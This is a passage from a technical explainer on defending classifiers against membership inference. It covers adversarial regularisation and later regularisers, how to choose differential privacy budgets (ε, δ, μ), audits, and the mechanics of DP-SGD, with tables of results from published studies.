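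| | Yes | 80.3% | 67.6% | 51.0% |

With the defence, the attack did little better than guessing on all four classifiers, and the classifiers lost between 1.1 and 4.4 points of accuracy. Nasr and colleagues plotted the predictions for members of one Purchase100 class. The undefended classifier gave the correct class a probability close to 1, while the defended one spread its probability over many classes. They also drew histograms of the probability given to the correct class for members and non-members. On Purchase100, the defence reduced the largest difference between the two histograms from 0.34 to 0.02. Nasr and colleagues note that such plots illustrate what an attacker can use but do not prove privacy.

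They then varied $\lambda$ on Purchase100:

| $\lambda$ | 0 (no defence) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training data | 100% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy on unseen data | 80.1% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 70.1% |
| Attack accuracy | 67.6% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 51.8% | 50.6% |

Most of the measured benefit comes with a regularisation weight of up to 3. Raising the weight from 3 to 10 lowers the classifier's accuracy by another 6.4 points but the attack's accuracy by only 1.2 points.

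The size of the reference set matters too. With 20,000 training records and $\lambda$ at 3, the results were:

| Reference records | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen data | 80.0% | 77.4% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 76.4% |
| Attack accuracy | 59.2% | 52.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% | 50.6% |

With 1,000 reference records, the classifier was almost as accurate as the undefended one, but it leaked much more membership information than with 5,000. Because a small sample represents the population poorly, the simulated attacker probably learns peculiarities of those 1,000 records that other non-members don't share. Training the classifier to defeat this attacker would then do little to stop a different one.

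Nasr and colleagues do not compare their defended classifier, which uses 20,000 training and 20,000 reference records, with an ordinary classifier trained on all 40,000. That would be the fair comparison, because developers who have 20,000 spare records from the right population could add them to the training data instead. Doing so would normally make the undefended classifier more accurate, and it would also tend to reduce how much any one record stands out. Setting records aside for reference matters little for Purchase100, which has almost 200,000 records, but it could matter a lot for a hospital with a few thousand patients.

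### What simpler attacks found

Song and Mittal trained the Purchase100 and Texas100 classifiers again, with and without the defence, and attacked them with thresholds on confidence and modified entropy, set separately for each class. They also saved the undefended classifier after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and picked the epoch at which its accuracy was closest to the defended classifier's. The last column gives the most successful of their attacks:

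| Classifier | Training | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on unseen data | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | Ordinary | 99.8% | 80.9% | 67.1% |
| | Adversarial regularisation | 92.7% | 76.6% | 59.5% |
| | Stopped early | 92.9% | 76.4% | 59.2% |
| Texas100 | Ordinary | 81.0% | 52.3% | 67.8% |
| | Adversarial regularisation | 56.6% | 46.4% | 58.6% |
| | Stopped early | 59.3% | 47.9% | 59.5% |

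The defence reduces leakage, but the attack still does much better than guessing. Stopping training early works about as well and needs no second model or reference set. On Texas100, the classifier stopped early leaked 0.9 points more than the defended one but was 1.5 points more accurate.

In the original results, the defended Purchase100 classifier had an overfitting gap of 15.7 points. The gap attack, which infers membership only from whether a prediction is correct, would therefore have been right about 58% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues reported an attack accuracy of 51.6%. Li and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and argue that no defence can be effective unless it closes the gap, however well it does against particular attacks. In their tests of many classifiers, the best attack always beat guessing by between half the gap and the whole gap.

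Part of the discrepancy may come from how Nasr and colleagues score attacks. Their formula averages the probability that the attacker gives to the right answer, instead of counting right answers. An attacker that gives every member a 0.52 probability of membership and every non-member 0.48 would identify everyone correctly but score only 52%, so a useful attack can score near 50%. For example, an attacker that sees only whether each Purchase100 prediction is correct and answers by the $p/(p+p')$ rule would give a membership probability of 0.55 for a correct prediction and 0.25 for a wrong one. Its guesses would match the gap attack's, but it would score only about 52% on the formula as written, close to the figure Nasr and colleagues reported.

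The scoring can't explain the CIFAR-100 results, though. The undefended AlexNet classifier correctly classified 99% of members and 44.7% of non-members. An attacker following the same rule would answer 0.69 for a correct prediction and 0.02 for a wrong one, and score about 68% on the same scale. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained scored 53.2%, even though it received the label and the prediction vector, which contain all the information the rule requires.

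A weak attacker is a problem during training as well as in testing. The classifier's penalty depends on the $h$ it is trained against, which may be far weaker than the best possible one. If the simulated attacker relies mostly on high confidence, the classifier can lower its penalty by becoming less confident on members, even if it still classifies many more members than non-members correctly. The attacker's success then drops towards guessing and the penalty stops driving further changes, but any attacker that checks the label can still use the remaining difference in accuracy. Developers who then test the classifier with the same kind of attacker will see a score near 50%. Nasr and colleagues describe only one attacker design, so they seem to have tested their classifier this way.

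The simulated attacker might be weak for several reasons. Song and Mittal point out that neural-network attackers depend on choices such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and that poor choices make a classifier look safer than it is. The attacker also gets only $k$ updates before the classifier changes again. Finally, a single network has to cover 100 classes, which could matter because Song and Mittal's attacks did better with a separate threshold for each class.

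Even a perfectly trained attacker would have another limitation, because it does not see the record's features. Nasr and colleagues write it as $h(x,y,f(x))$, but the network they built has branches only for the prediction vector and the label. It therefore cannot learn that a confidence of 0.90 is normal for one patient and suspicious for another. LiRA's strength comes from comparing the model's output on each record with what is normal for that record.

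Nasr and colleagues also compared their method with L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on the squared size of the classifier's parameters. They stressed that L2 had to reduce the classifier's accuracy to 32.1% to bring the attack's accuracy down to 50.6%. But a much weaker L2 penalty lowered the attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 60% and slightly raised the classifier's, to 81.3%. Given the re-test, this looks like the better trade-off, because adversarial regularisation left the attack at 59.5% and the classifier at 76.6%. The comparison is rough, since nobody ran the threshold attacks on that L2 classifier, and those attacks might have exceeded 60%.

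All of these scores are averages of the kind that Carlini and colleagues warn against. *SeqMIA* (2024) gives one result at a low false positive rate, for an attack that uses a sequence of measurements instead of a single one. On a classifier for CINIC-10, another collection of small images, the attack identified 6.89% of members without a defence and 24.62% with adversarial regularisation, at a 0.1% false positive rate. The result covers only one architecture and dataset, but it suggests that the defence can make the most exposed members easier to identify.

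### Later regularisers

Several later defences still change the training objective but drop the simulated attacker. Li and colleagues propose one that directly compares predictions on members with predictions on a reference set, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A fixed formula converts each prediction vector into a long list of features. MMD is the distance between the average list for members and the average list for reference records, and the classifier's penalty grows with this distance. They compare records of the same class, so the classifier cannot reduce the penalty merely by offsetting differences in one class with differences in another. Because the formula is fixed, the defence does not need to train a second network, which could lag behind the classifier.

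They combine this with mix-up, which trains the classifier on blends of two records rather than on the original records. A blend might be 70% of one image and 30% of another, with a label that is 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". Mix-up often improves accuracy on unseen data, but it lowered accuracy substantially on Purchase100, possibly because blending makes little sense for yes-or-no features. They therefore used MMD alone on that dataset.

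Li and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that changed accuracy by no more than one point. They ran seven black-box attacks, including the gap attack, thresholds on the loss and on the probability of the correct class, and attacks that train neural networks. The best attack scored:

| Data | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of five designs | 65.8% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-100, average of five designs | 81.8% | 63.3% |
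| Purchase100, MMD only | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| Texas100 | 69.1% | 61.0% |

These reductions are substantial, with almost no loss of classifier accuracy, and were measured using a stronger set of attacks than Nasr and colleagues used. But the defended classifiers still leak membership information, and the tests, which predate LiRA, measured only the attacks' average accuracy.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the defence moves the risk onto the reference records, which are used in training even though the classifier never tries to predict their labels. Attacks that tried to tell reference records from unseen ones were right at most 50.7% of the time. Adversarial regularisation treats its reference set in a similar way, so the result may also apply there. But its simulated attacker trains on those records, so a cautious developer would repeat the check.

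RelaxLoss is simpler still. As Aerni and colleagues describe it, it keeps the training loss above a fixed threshold, so that the classifier never becomes extremely confident on its members. It needs no reference set. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025), which proposes a different defence of its own, tested RelaxLoss and adversarial regularisation on two image datasets and on SST-2, a collection of film reviews that a language model classifies as positive or negative. Each cell below gives accuracy on unseen data, followed by the success of the best of six attacks:

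| Data | No defence | Adversarial regularisation | RelaxLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% / 63.9% | 75.7% / 58.4% | 78.9% / 59.1% |
| ImageNet-10 | 79.6% / 60.0% | 73.2% / 54.3% | 76.5% / 54.6% |
| SST-2 | 86.4% / 56.7% | 70.9% / 51.5% | 83.9% / 51.5% |

The two defences protected members about equally, but RelaxLoss kept more accuracy on all three datasets. Four of the six attacks used thresholds on confidence, loss, entropy and modified entropy. The other two were a shadow-model attack and a small version of LiRA with five shadow models. The attacker trained the shadow models without the defence, so an attacker who adapted to it might do better against either method. The study used $\lambda=3$ throughout, which may have been a poor choice for the film reviews.

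In *TIER*, Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026) propose a regulariser that targets attacks that use explanations. Some services return a map of the pixels that most influenced a prediction. An attacker can mask those pixels and measure the drop in the classifier's confidence, which tends to be sharper for members. During training, the regulariser masks the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels in each image. It then penalises the classifier if its prediction changes a lot or if the drop in confidence varies widely from image to image. This needs neither a reference set nor a simulated attacker.

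They tested TIER on five image datasets with seven explanation methods. On traffic signs without TIER, the attack identified between 12% and 37% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, depending on the explanation method. With TIER it identified at most 0.15%, and the classifier lost only one point of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, TIER reduced the attack's accuracy from 79–87% to 58–60% and the classifier's from 48% to 42%.

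These tests are too narrow because they cover only explanation-guided attacks. On CIFAR-100, the defended classifier correctly classified 74% of its training images and 42% of unseen ones. With this 32-point gap, the gap attack would be right about 66% of the time, which is better than any of the explanation-guided attacks on the same classifier. The traffic-sign classifier had a gap of only 9 points, so its protection is more convincing.

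### Choosing the settings

Adversarial regularisation can reduce a classifier's accuracy, so the first check is whether the undefended classifier leaks enough to justify that loss. On the film reviews, the best attack was right only 56.7% of the time before any defence, and adversarial regularisation lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 15 points. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* attributes the poor result to the pretrained language model, which already behaved much the same on members and non-members, leaving the simulated attacker little to learn from.

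There is no standard value of $\lambda$. Nasr and colleagues used 2 for Texas100, 3 for Purchase100 and 6 for CIFAR-100. Developers can train several classifiers with values in a similar range and compare them, but they should test each one with attacks that weren't used in its training, including the per-class thresholds and the gap attack. The simulated attacker's score is a poor guide because the classifier was trained to lower it.

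The usual choice for $k$ is 1. Goodfellow and colleagues chose it for their own networks because it needed the least computation, and the 2025 re-test of adversarial regularisation used it too. Each round takes about as much computation as one ordinary update of the classifier plus $k$ updates of the attacker. A larger $k$ keeps the attacker closer to its best response, although Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training it to completion on limited data would make it overfit. One way to check the choice is to freeze the finished classifier and train a new attacker against it for much longer. If the new attacker does clearly better on records it hasn't seen, the one used in training was too weak, and either $k$ or the attacker's design needs to change.

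On Purchase100, a reference set a quarter the size of the training set gave most of the measured benefit, and one of equal size gave a little more. The reference records have to come from the same population as the training data. If the members are patients from one hospital and the reference records come from another, the attacker may learn to tell the hospitals apart, and the penalty will then train the model to hide that difference instead of the difference between members and non-members. The reference records also need labels, because the attacker takes the label as an input.

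Developers often stop training early, when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves, but by then the classifier may already have memorised its training examples. When Khalil and colleagues tested early stopping on one benchmark, the classifier still reached 99.97% accuracy on its training data, and attacks worked as well as they had without early stopping. The useful baseline for adversarial regularisation is the one Song and Mittal used, an undefended classifier taken from an earlier epoch, when its accuracy matched the defended classifier's.

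A second baseline should use ordinary regularisation. On the same benchmark, Khalil and colleagues found that an L2 penalty raised accuracy on unseen data from 87.9% to 91.5%. L2, alone or with dropout, gave the best balance of accuracy and privacy among the measures they tried. Label smoothing, which trains the classifier towards slightly uncertain labels, increased leakage. Jebreel and Sánchez likewise found that measures against overfitting weakened LiRA without reducing the classifier's accuracy. Adversarial regularisation is worth the extra model and reference set only if it leaks less than both baselines at the same accuracy.

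## Choosing a differential privacy budget

Unlike adversarial regularisation, differential privacy comes with a guarantee. Developers choose how strict that guarantee is before training by setting two numbers, ε and δ.

Take two training sets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as one patient's blood results. Researchers call these datasets neighbours. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could lead to many different models, some more likely than others. A training method $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible models,

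$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Either neighbouring dataset can be $D$, so the patient's record can neither raise nor lower the chance of any result by much. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could have any effect and the model would learn nothing. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) point out in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* that a method without randomness can meet the definition only in trivial cases.

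Practitioners call ε the privacy budget because privacy losses add up. Ten analyses of the same data, each with an ε of 0.1, have a combined ε of at most 1. A hospital that retrains its model on the same patients every year and publishes each version uses more of the budget each time.

### From ε to a limit on attacks

Any membership attack sorts the possible models into those on which it answers "member" and those on which it answers "non-member". Let $S$ be the first group. The chance of landing in $S$ is then the attack's true positive rate (TPR) if the patient's record was in the training data, and its false positive rate (FPR) if it wasn't. The definition therefore requires

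$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{TPR}+\delta$$

These rates describe one record over many possible training runs, so the limit protects each record separately. Differential privacy also limits an attack that reverses all its answers, which gives $1-\text{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\text{TPR})+\delta$. When δ is close to zero and members and non-members are equally likely, the most accurate attack that both limits allow has a false positive rate of about $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and is right with probability of about $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

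| ε | Best possible accuracy | Highest TPR at a 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An ε of 1 gives a weak limit on an attack's accuracy but a much stronger one on attacks that must produce few false positives. It allows an accuracy of 73.1%, which is higher than the 67.1% that the best of Song and Mittal's attacks achieved on the undefended Purchase100 classifier. However, an attack can only reach 73.1% by misclassifying 27% of non-members as members. If its false positive rate must stay at one in a thousand, it can identify less than three times as many members as guessing would. At an ε of 8, the definition rules out practically nothing.

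How certain an attacker can become also depends on their prior suspicion. If δ is negligible, seeing the model can multiply the odds that someone is a member by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With an ε of 1, a 10% suspicion can grow to at most 23%. With an ε of 7, the same suspicion can grow to more than 99%, as an example on the blog *Ted is writing things* shows.

The other number, δ, allows for rare events in which the $e^{\varepsilon}$ limit fails. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, warn that these failures can be total. For example, a version of the "name and shame" defence that picks one of $n$ people at random and publishes their record satisfies the definition as long as δ is greater than $1/n$. With the Gaussian noise that developers normally use in private training, δ instead covers unlikely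 noise values that reveal only somewhat more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ allows.

### Trade-off curves

A private training run satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, with a larger ε for a smaller δ, so any single pair leaves out much of what is known about an attacker's chances. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), Dong, Roth and Su proposed using a curve $f$ to describe the whole trade-off between an attack's false positives and the members it misses. For each false positive rate, $f$ gives the lowest share of members that an attack must miss. A method is $f$-differentially private if no attack on any pair of neighbouring datasets can miss a smaller share than $f$ gives.

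One family of curves is especially useful. Suppose that the attacker sees a single number instead of a model. The number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 if the record was left out and on μ if it was included. A training method has μ-Gaussian differential privacy if attacking its model is at least as hard as this guessing game. The attacker's best strategy is to answer "member" whenever the number exceeds some threshold, and moving the threshold traces out the curve

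$$\text{TPR}=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})+\mu\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold has to be 3.09. If μ is 1, that is only 2.09 above the centre of the members' curve, and 1.8% of that curve lies beyond it. The best accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members is $\Phi(\mu/2)$, or 69%.

Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, list the ε that corresponds to each μ when δ is 0.00001. The table below compares the limits from the full curve with the limits that follow from the (ε, δ) pair alone:

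| μ | ε | Best accuracy: curve | Best accuracy: pair | TPR at 0.1% FPR: curve | TPR at 0.1% FPR: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 59.9% | 88.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 69.1% | 98.8% | 1.8% | 8.1% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 77.3% | 99.9% | 5.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 84.1% | over 99.9% | 13.8% | over 99.9% |

The two sets of limits can describe the same training run, so an ε of 7 or 10 may be much less alarming than it looks. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with an ε of 8. According to its curve, an attack can identify at most 61% of members at a 10% false positive rate. If only the (ε, δ) pair were known, that limit would be more than 99.9%.

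They recommend reporting μ, partly because ε values with different δs are not comparable. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They found that a single μ describes DP-SGD, the standard private training method, almost perfectly when it adds enough noise and runs for at least 400 steps. To find μ, developers need the full curve of ε against δ from an accountant, a program that calculates a training run's privacy loss. A single (ε, δ) pair is not enough, since some methods that satisfy it have no finite μ.

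*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) sets the amount of noise without choosing ε. Developers state the highest true positive rate they will accept for an attack at a given false positive rate, and a search finds the least noise that guarantees this limit. This reduced the noise needed for the same limit by up to half, compared with choosing ε first and translating it into attack risk. On a film-review classifier built on GPT-2, the reduction raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

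Attack accuracy alone is not a good basis for choosing how much noise to add. Relying on it allows less noise, but the reduction can let an attacker identify more members at low false positive rates, where the attacker can be confident in each identification.

### Guarantees against membership inference only

Differential privacy assumes a very powerful attacker, and some researchers have tried to prove limits on what a more ordinary attacker can do. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023), Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci keep the trade-off curve but assume an attacker who cannot plant records in the training data or choose what else is in it. The target record is a random draw from the population instead of the worst case. They call this guarantee $f$-membership inference privacy. Any $f$-differentially private method also satisfies it with the same curve, but the reverse is not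 true.

Random variation in everyone else's records now helps to hide the target, so ordinary training may already give some protection. On CIFAR-10, Leemann and colleagues needed no added noise for any μ of 0.86 or more. However, they trained only the last layer, with 650 parameters, of a network pretrained on CIFAR-100. In their analysis the guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows relative to the batch size, so the result is weak evidence about training a large network from scratch. The calculation also requires a limit on how unusual a record's effect on training can be.

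Leemann and colleagues argue that limiting the whole curve also protects the most vulnerable people. This seems too optimistic, because both error rates are averages over records, which can hide a few badly exposed people.

Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, keep the worst-case record but limit only the attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. They use a measure called Bayes security, which is 1 minus the greatest possible advantage. A Bayes security of 0.98 means that an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members is right at most 51% of the time. For DP-SGD, their formula implies that the best attack's accuracy is at most about

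$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{p\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $p$ is the chance that a record is used in any one training step, $T$ is the number of steps and $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier, which sets the amount of noise. To keep attacks to 51% over 5,000 steps with $\sigma=1$, each step could use only about 35 records out of 100,000.

The formula is quick to calculate, but it is an approximation, and Cherubin and colleagues advise against using it when $\sigma$ is below 1. It is also loose at low false positive rates. In one of their examples, it bounded the true positive rate at 3.8% for a false positive rate of 1%, while the full trade-off curve gave a bound of 1.2%.

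Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, removed the approximation for one version of DP-SGD, in which each pass through the data uses every record once, at a random step. With $M$ steps per pass and $E$ passes, the accuracy of any attack is at most

$$\frac12+\frac14\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{e^{1/\sigma^2}-1}{M}\right)^{E}-1}$$

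With 500 steps per pass, 20 passes and $\sigma=1$, the formula gives an attack accuracy of 56.7%. Using it to meet an accuracy target took somewhat more noise than an exact calculation required, and the exact calculation takes only seconds. Both methods limit only accuracy, so a developer worried about attackers identifying members with high confidence should also check the full curve.

### What the guarantee leaves out

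Differential privacy protects the unit by which neighbouring datasets differ. If that unit is one record, a patient with five hospital visits has weaker protection than the published ε suggests. Removing all five visits takes five steps between neighbouring datasets, and each step can multiply the probability of an output by up to $e^{\varepsilon}$. An ε of 1 therefore guarantees this patient no more than an ε of 5 would guarantee a patient with one visit, and the effective δ also grows. This is how Knolle and colleagues could find patients whom an attack identified more often than the single-record guarantee allows.

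Near and Darais give similar examples from outside medicine. Protecting taxi trips individually hides any one journey but not the address a passenger returns to every night. Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy more important than ε in many ways, and recommend protecting all of a person's data by default. One way to do this is to cap the number of records each person contributes and add enough noise to hide that many records. A lower cap needs less noise but discards more data.

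Correlated records cause a similar problem. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal note that the guarantee can degrade when records depend on each other. Suppose that the members of a family always join a medical study together. An attacker who wants to know whether one of them took part can look for traces of the whole family. The guarantee for one record still holds, but the attacker is trying to distinguish between two possible datasets that differ by several records. Capping each person's contributions doesn't help, because the records belong to different people.

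Differential privacy also allows a model to reveal facts about a whole population, such as a link between certain blood values and a disease, because these facts would barely change if one person's record were removed. A private model does not protect against other leaks from the same data, such as a stolen patient database or exact statistics published alongside the model, which would expose people regardless of ε.

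### Audits, and why real attacks fall short

An accountant gives an upper limit on ε. Developers can get a lower limit by attacking their own training method, which researchers call an audit. They train many models with a canary in the data and many without it, and measure how well an attack tells the two groups apart. Rearranging the first inequality gives

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

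If an attack implies a lower bound on ε that is clearly above the value the developers claim, their code or their calculation is wrong. A low bound proves much less, because the true ε may be far higher. For example, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which implies an ε of at least 4.4. But ordinary training did not limit any record's influence on those classifiers, so it offered no useful ε.

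The number of models also limits how high a lower bound on ε an audit can establish. Suppose the developers train 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and the attack classifies every model correctly. At 95% confidence for each rate, the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.3% and the true positive rate as low as 99.7%. The audit then shows only that ε is at least about 5.8.

Audits can come close to the accountant's upper limit, but Gomez and colleagues note that this happens only when the attacker chooses the entire training set. Such an audit may compare an empty dataset with one that contains a single record. A real attacker faces thousands of other people's records and doesn't know exactly what they are.

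The usual calculations also assume that the attacker sees the model after every training step, whereas most real attackers see only the finished model. Cherubin and colleagues tried but failed to prove a tighter limit for attackers who see only the finished model. Finally, the calculations assume that the target record has the largest effect the method allows every time it is used in training. Most real records have less effect, particularly once the model has learned to predict them.

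The gap between how well attacks perform and the theoretical limit depends on the model. When Ertan and van Dijk attacked privately trained image classifiers, their attacks on ResNet-18, a deep network, performed close to random guessing. On a linear model, the best possible attack came very close to the exact theoretical limit. They also proved that some model reaches that limit, so nobody can lower it for all models without further assumptions. The gap helps explain why training with a very large ε can still be a useful defence in practice, though without a guarantee.

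### Choosing the numbers

The first choice is the unit of protection, which for medical data should normally be the patient. The second is δ. Kulynych and colleagues report that developers usually set it between 0.00000001 and 0.00001, and by convention below 1 divided by the number of records. A δ of 0.00001 is five times smaller than this limit for a hospital with 20,000 patients, but ten times too large for one with a million. Anyone comparing two published guarantees should also check how each defines neighbouring datasets, because some definitions replace one record with another instead of adding or removing one.

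Choosing ε or μ is easier if the hospital starts from the harm it wants to limit. Suppose it expects an attacker to try the model on a group in which 1% of people are patients, and wants at most 10% of the attacker's accusations to be right. The true positive rate can then be no more than 11 times the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this gives a μ of about 0.8, which corresponds to an ε of 3.4 when δ is 0.00001. If the hospital had relied on ε and δ alone, it would have needed an ε of 2.4 and more noise. But the 10% limit holds only for attacks with false positive rates of 0.1% or more. If a more cautious attacker wrongly accuses only one non-patient in 100,000, up to 21% of their accusations could be right. If that is unacceptable, the hospital should set its target at this lower false positive rate.

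NIST's guidance leaves much of the choice of ε to the developer. In the December 2023 draft, Near and Darais say that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They say the protection is less clear above 1, and note that many deployments have used values up to 20. Near, Darais and colleagues published the final guidelines in March 2025, with changes that NIST said were meant to make the wording more precise. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said there is "no simple answer" to the question of how to balance privacy with usefulness.

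Kulynych and Honkela suggest converting older advice about ε to the Gaussian measure, μ, by dividing by five, or by three if rare events don't matter. Dividing by five turns an ε of 1 into a μ of 0.2, which allows a true positive rate of only 0.19% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Dividing by five is cautious because it starts from guarantees with a δ of zero, which are stricter than the pairs in the table above.

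Machine learning projects often use looser budgets than this. Kulynych and colleagues give 2 to 10 as the usual range for ε in models accurate enough to be useful. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) mentions a language model with an ε of 2 and an image classifier with an ε of 8. The US Census Bureau's system for protecting its 2020 data has a μ of 2.702, according to Gomez and colleagues. At that level, an attack could be right up to 91% of the time and could identify up to 35% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

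As Cherubin and colleagues point out, being in a census is hardly a secret, though a person's answers may be. The same curve limits how well an attacker can guess those answers. With a μ of 2.702, an attacker who had a 10% chance of guessing right before the release could have up to a 92% chance afterwards. Real attackers may never approach this worst case, but developers who choose a budget this loose are relying on attacks being weaker than the guarantee allows, so they should also test the finished model with canaries.

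## Training with DP-SGD

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network within a chosen privacy budget. At each step of stochastic gradient descent, it limits how much any one record can contribute and adds random noise to the total. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) refined the method for neural networks and explained why developers can't simply train as usual and add noise to the finished model. In general, nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move a network's final parameters, so the noise would have to cover the worst case, which would ruin the model. DP-SGD adds noise during training instead because a record's contribution to a single step is easy to limit.

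### One step of training

A record's gradient has one number per parameter, which measures how fast the loss on that record changes as the parameter changes. DP-SGD repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch by including each of the $N$ training records independently with probability $B/N$, so that the batch contains $B$ records on average.
2. Calculate the gradient separately for each record in the batch.
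3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than the clipping norm $C$, shrink it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add noise to each coordinate of the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$. The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by $B$.
7. Multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

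Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the batch contains three patients. Both $C$ and $\sigma$ are 1. Patient 1 has odd blood values that the model predicts badly, which gives a long gradient:

| | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Patient 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Patient 3 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
| Sum | (3.3, 2.4) | | (0.9, 0.2) |

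If the two noise values are −0.5 and 0.7, the noisy sum is (0.4, 0.9). Dividing by 3 gives (0.13, 0.30), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameters fall by 0.013 and 0.030.

In this tiny batch, the noise is about as large as the sum. With 3,000 patients and the same mix of gradients, the sum would be (900, 200) and the noise would still have a standard deviation of 1.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that step 6 divides by the expected batch size, not the actual one. The actual size depends on whether the patient's record is in the batch, so dividing by it would let that record slightly change everyone else's share of the update.

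### Why clipping comes before noise

Leaving out patient 1 moves the unclipped sum by a distance of 5 but the clipped sum by only 1. Gradients have no natural upper limit, so another record might have a gradient of length 500, and noise that hides a change of 5 would not hide a change of 500. After clipping, no record can move the sum by more than $C$. An attacker who knew all the other gradients would see a draw from one of two bell curves, each with standard deviation $\sigma C$, whose centres are at most $C$ apart. Guessing which curve the draw came from is the game that defines Gaussian differential privacy, with $\mu=1/\sigma$.

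Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, for stability, but there they can clip the batch's average gradient. Clipping only the average isn't enough for privacy, because one very large gradient could still determine the average's direction.

Clipping also distorts the update. In the example, it shrinks patient 1's gradient to a fifth of its length and leaves patient 2's unchanged, so the model learns less from the patient it predicts worst. A larger $C$ reduces this distortion but requires more noise.

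### How the privacy loss adds up

Random sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee. If each step uses a random 1% of the records, any one patient's record is left out of about 99% of the steps, and the attacker doesn't know which ones.

Without sampling, the μ values of separate steps combine as $\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+\dots}$. With σ = 4, each step has a μ of 0.25, so 10,000 steps have a total μ of 25, which gives essentially no protection. Abadi and colleagues accounted for sampling 1% of the data at each step and calculated an ε of 1.26 for the same 10,000 steps, with δ = 0.00001. The best general method available at the time gave an ε of 9.34.

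Their improvement came from the moments accountant. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of how many times likelier it is with the record than without it. For a range of values of $\lambda$, the accountant calculates

$$\alpha(\lambda)=\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\cdot\text{loss}}\big]$$

for one step, in the worst case. These values can simply be added over all the steps. The accountant then converts the total into a guarantee with

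$$\delta=\min_\lambda e^{\alpha(\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon}$$

Rényi accountants later used much the same idea. Converting a Rényi guarantee to (ε, δ) loses some precision, so newer accountants compute the whole distribution of the privacy loss numerically. Chua and colleagues compared the two methods for one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001. The Rényi accountant gave an ε of 3.43 and the numerical one gave 1.96. Google's open-source dp_accounting library can do the numerical calculation.

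A paper can appear to improve on an earlier result just by switching privacy accountants, without any change to the training. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, therefore recommend naming the accountant and, ideally, always using an exact one.

Calculations that use only the noisy gradients cause no further privacy loss. Developers can therefore replace the plain update with momentum or Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each parameter, and keep the same privacy guarantee.

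### How much noise a budget requires

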